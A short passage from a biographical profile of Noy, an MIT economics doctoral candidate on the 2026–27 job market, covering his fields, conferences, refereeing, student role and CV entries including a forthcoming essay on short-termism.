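### Present position

Noy is in the final stage of his doctorate at MIT and is looking for his next post. MIT Economics lists him among twenty job market candidates for 2026–27, with political economy and behavioural economics as his fields. Whitney Zhang is on the same list, in labour economics. Candidates usually apply in the autumn for posts that begin the following year.

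Noy first became known for research on work, and his listed fields reflect his move away from it. In 2024 he attended a summer academy on American political economy and presented at a conference for early-career behavioural economists. He has refereed for several leading journals, including the *American Economic Review* and the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. He was treasurer of MIT's Graduate Economic Association in 2024–25.

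Noy's CV, whose latest entries are for 2024–25, omits the culture war project. It includes "The Short-Termism of 'Hard' Economics", which he wrote with Ilan Noy for *Essays on Longtermism*, an Oxford University Press volume listed as forthcoming.
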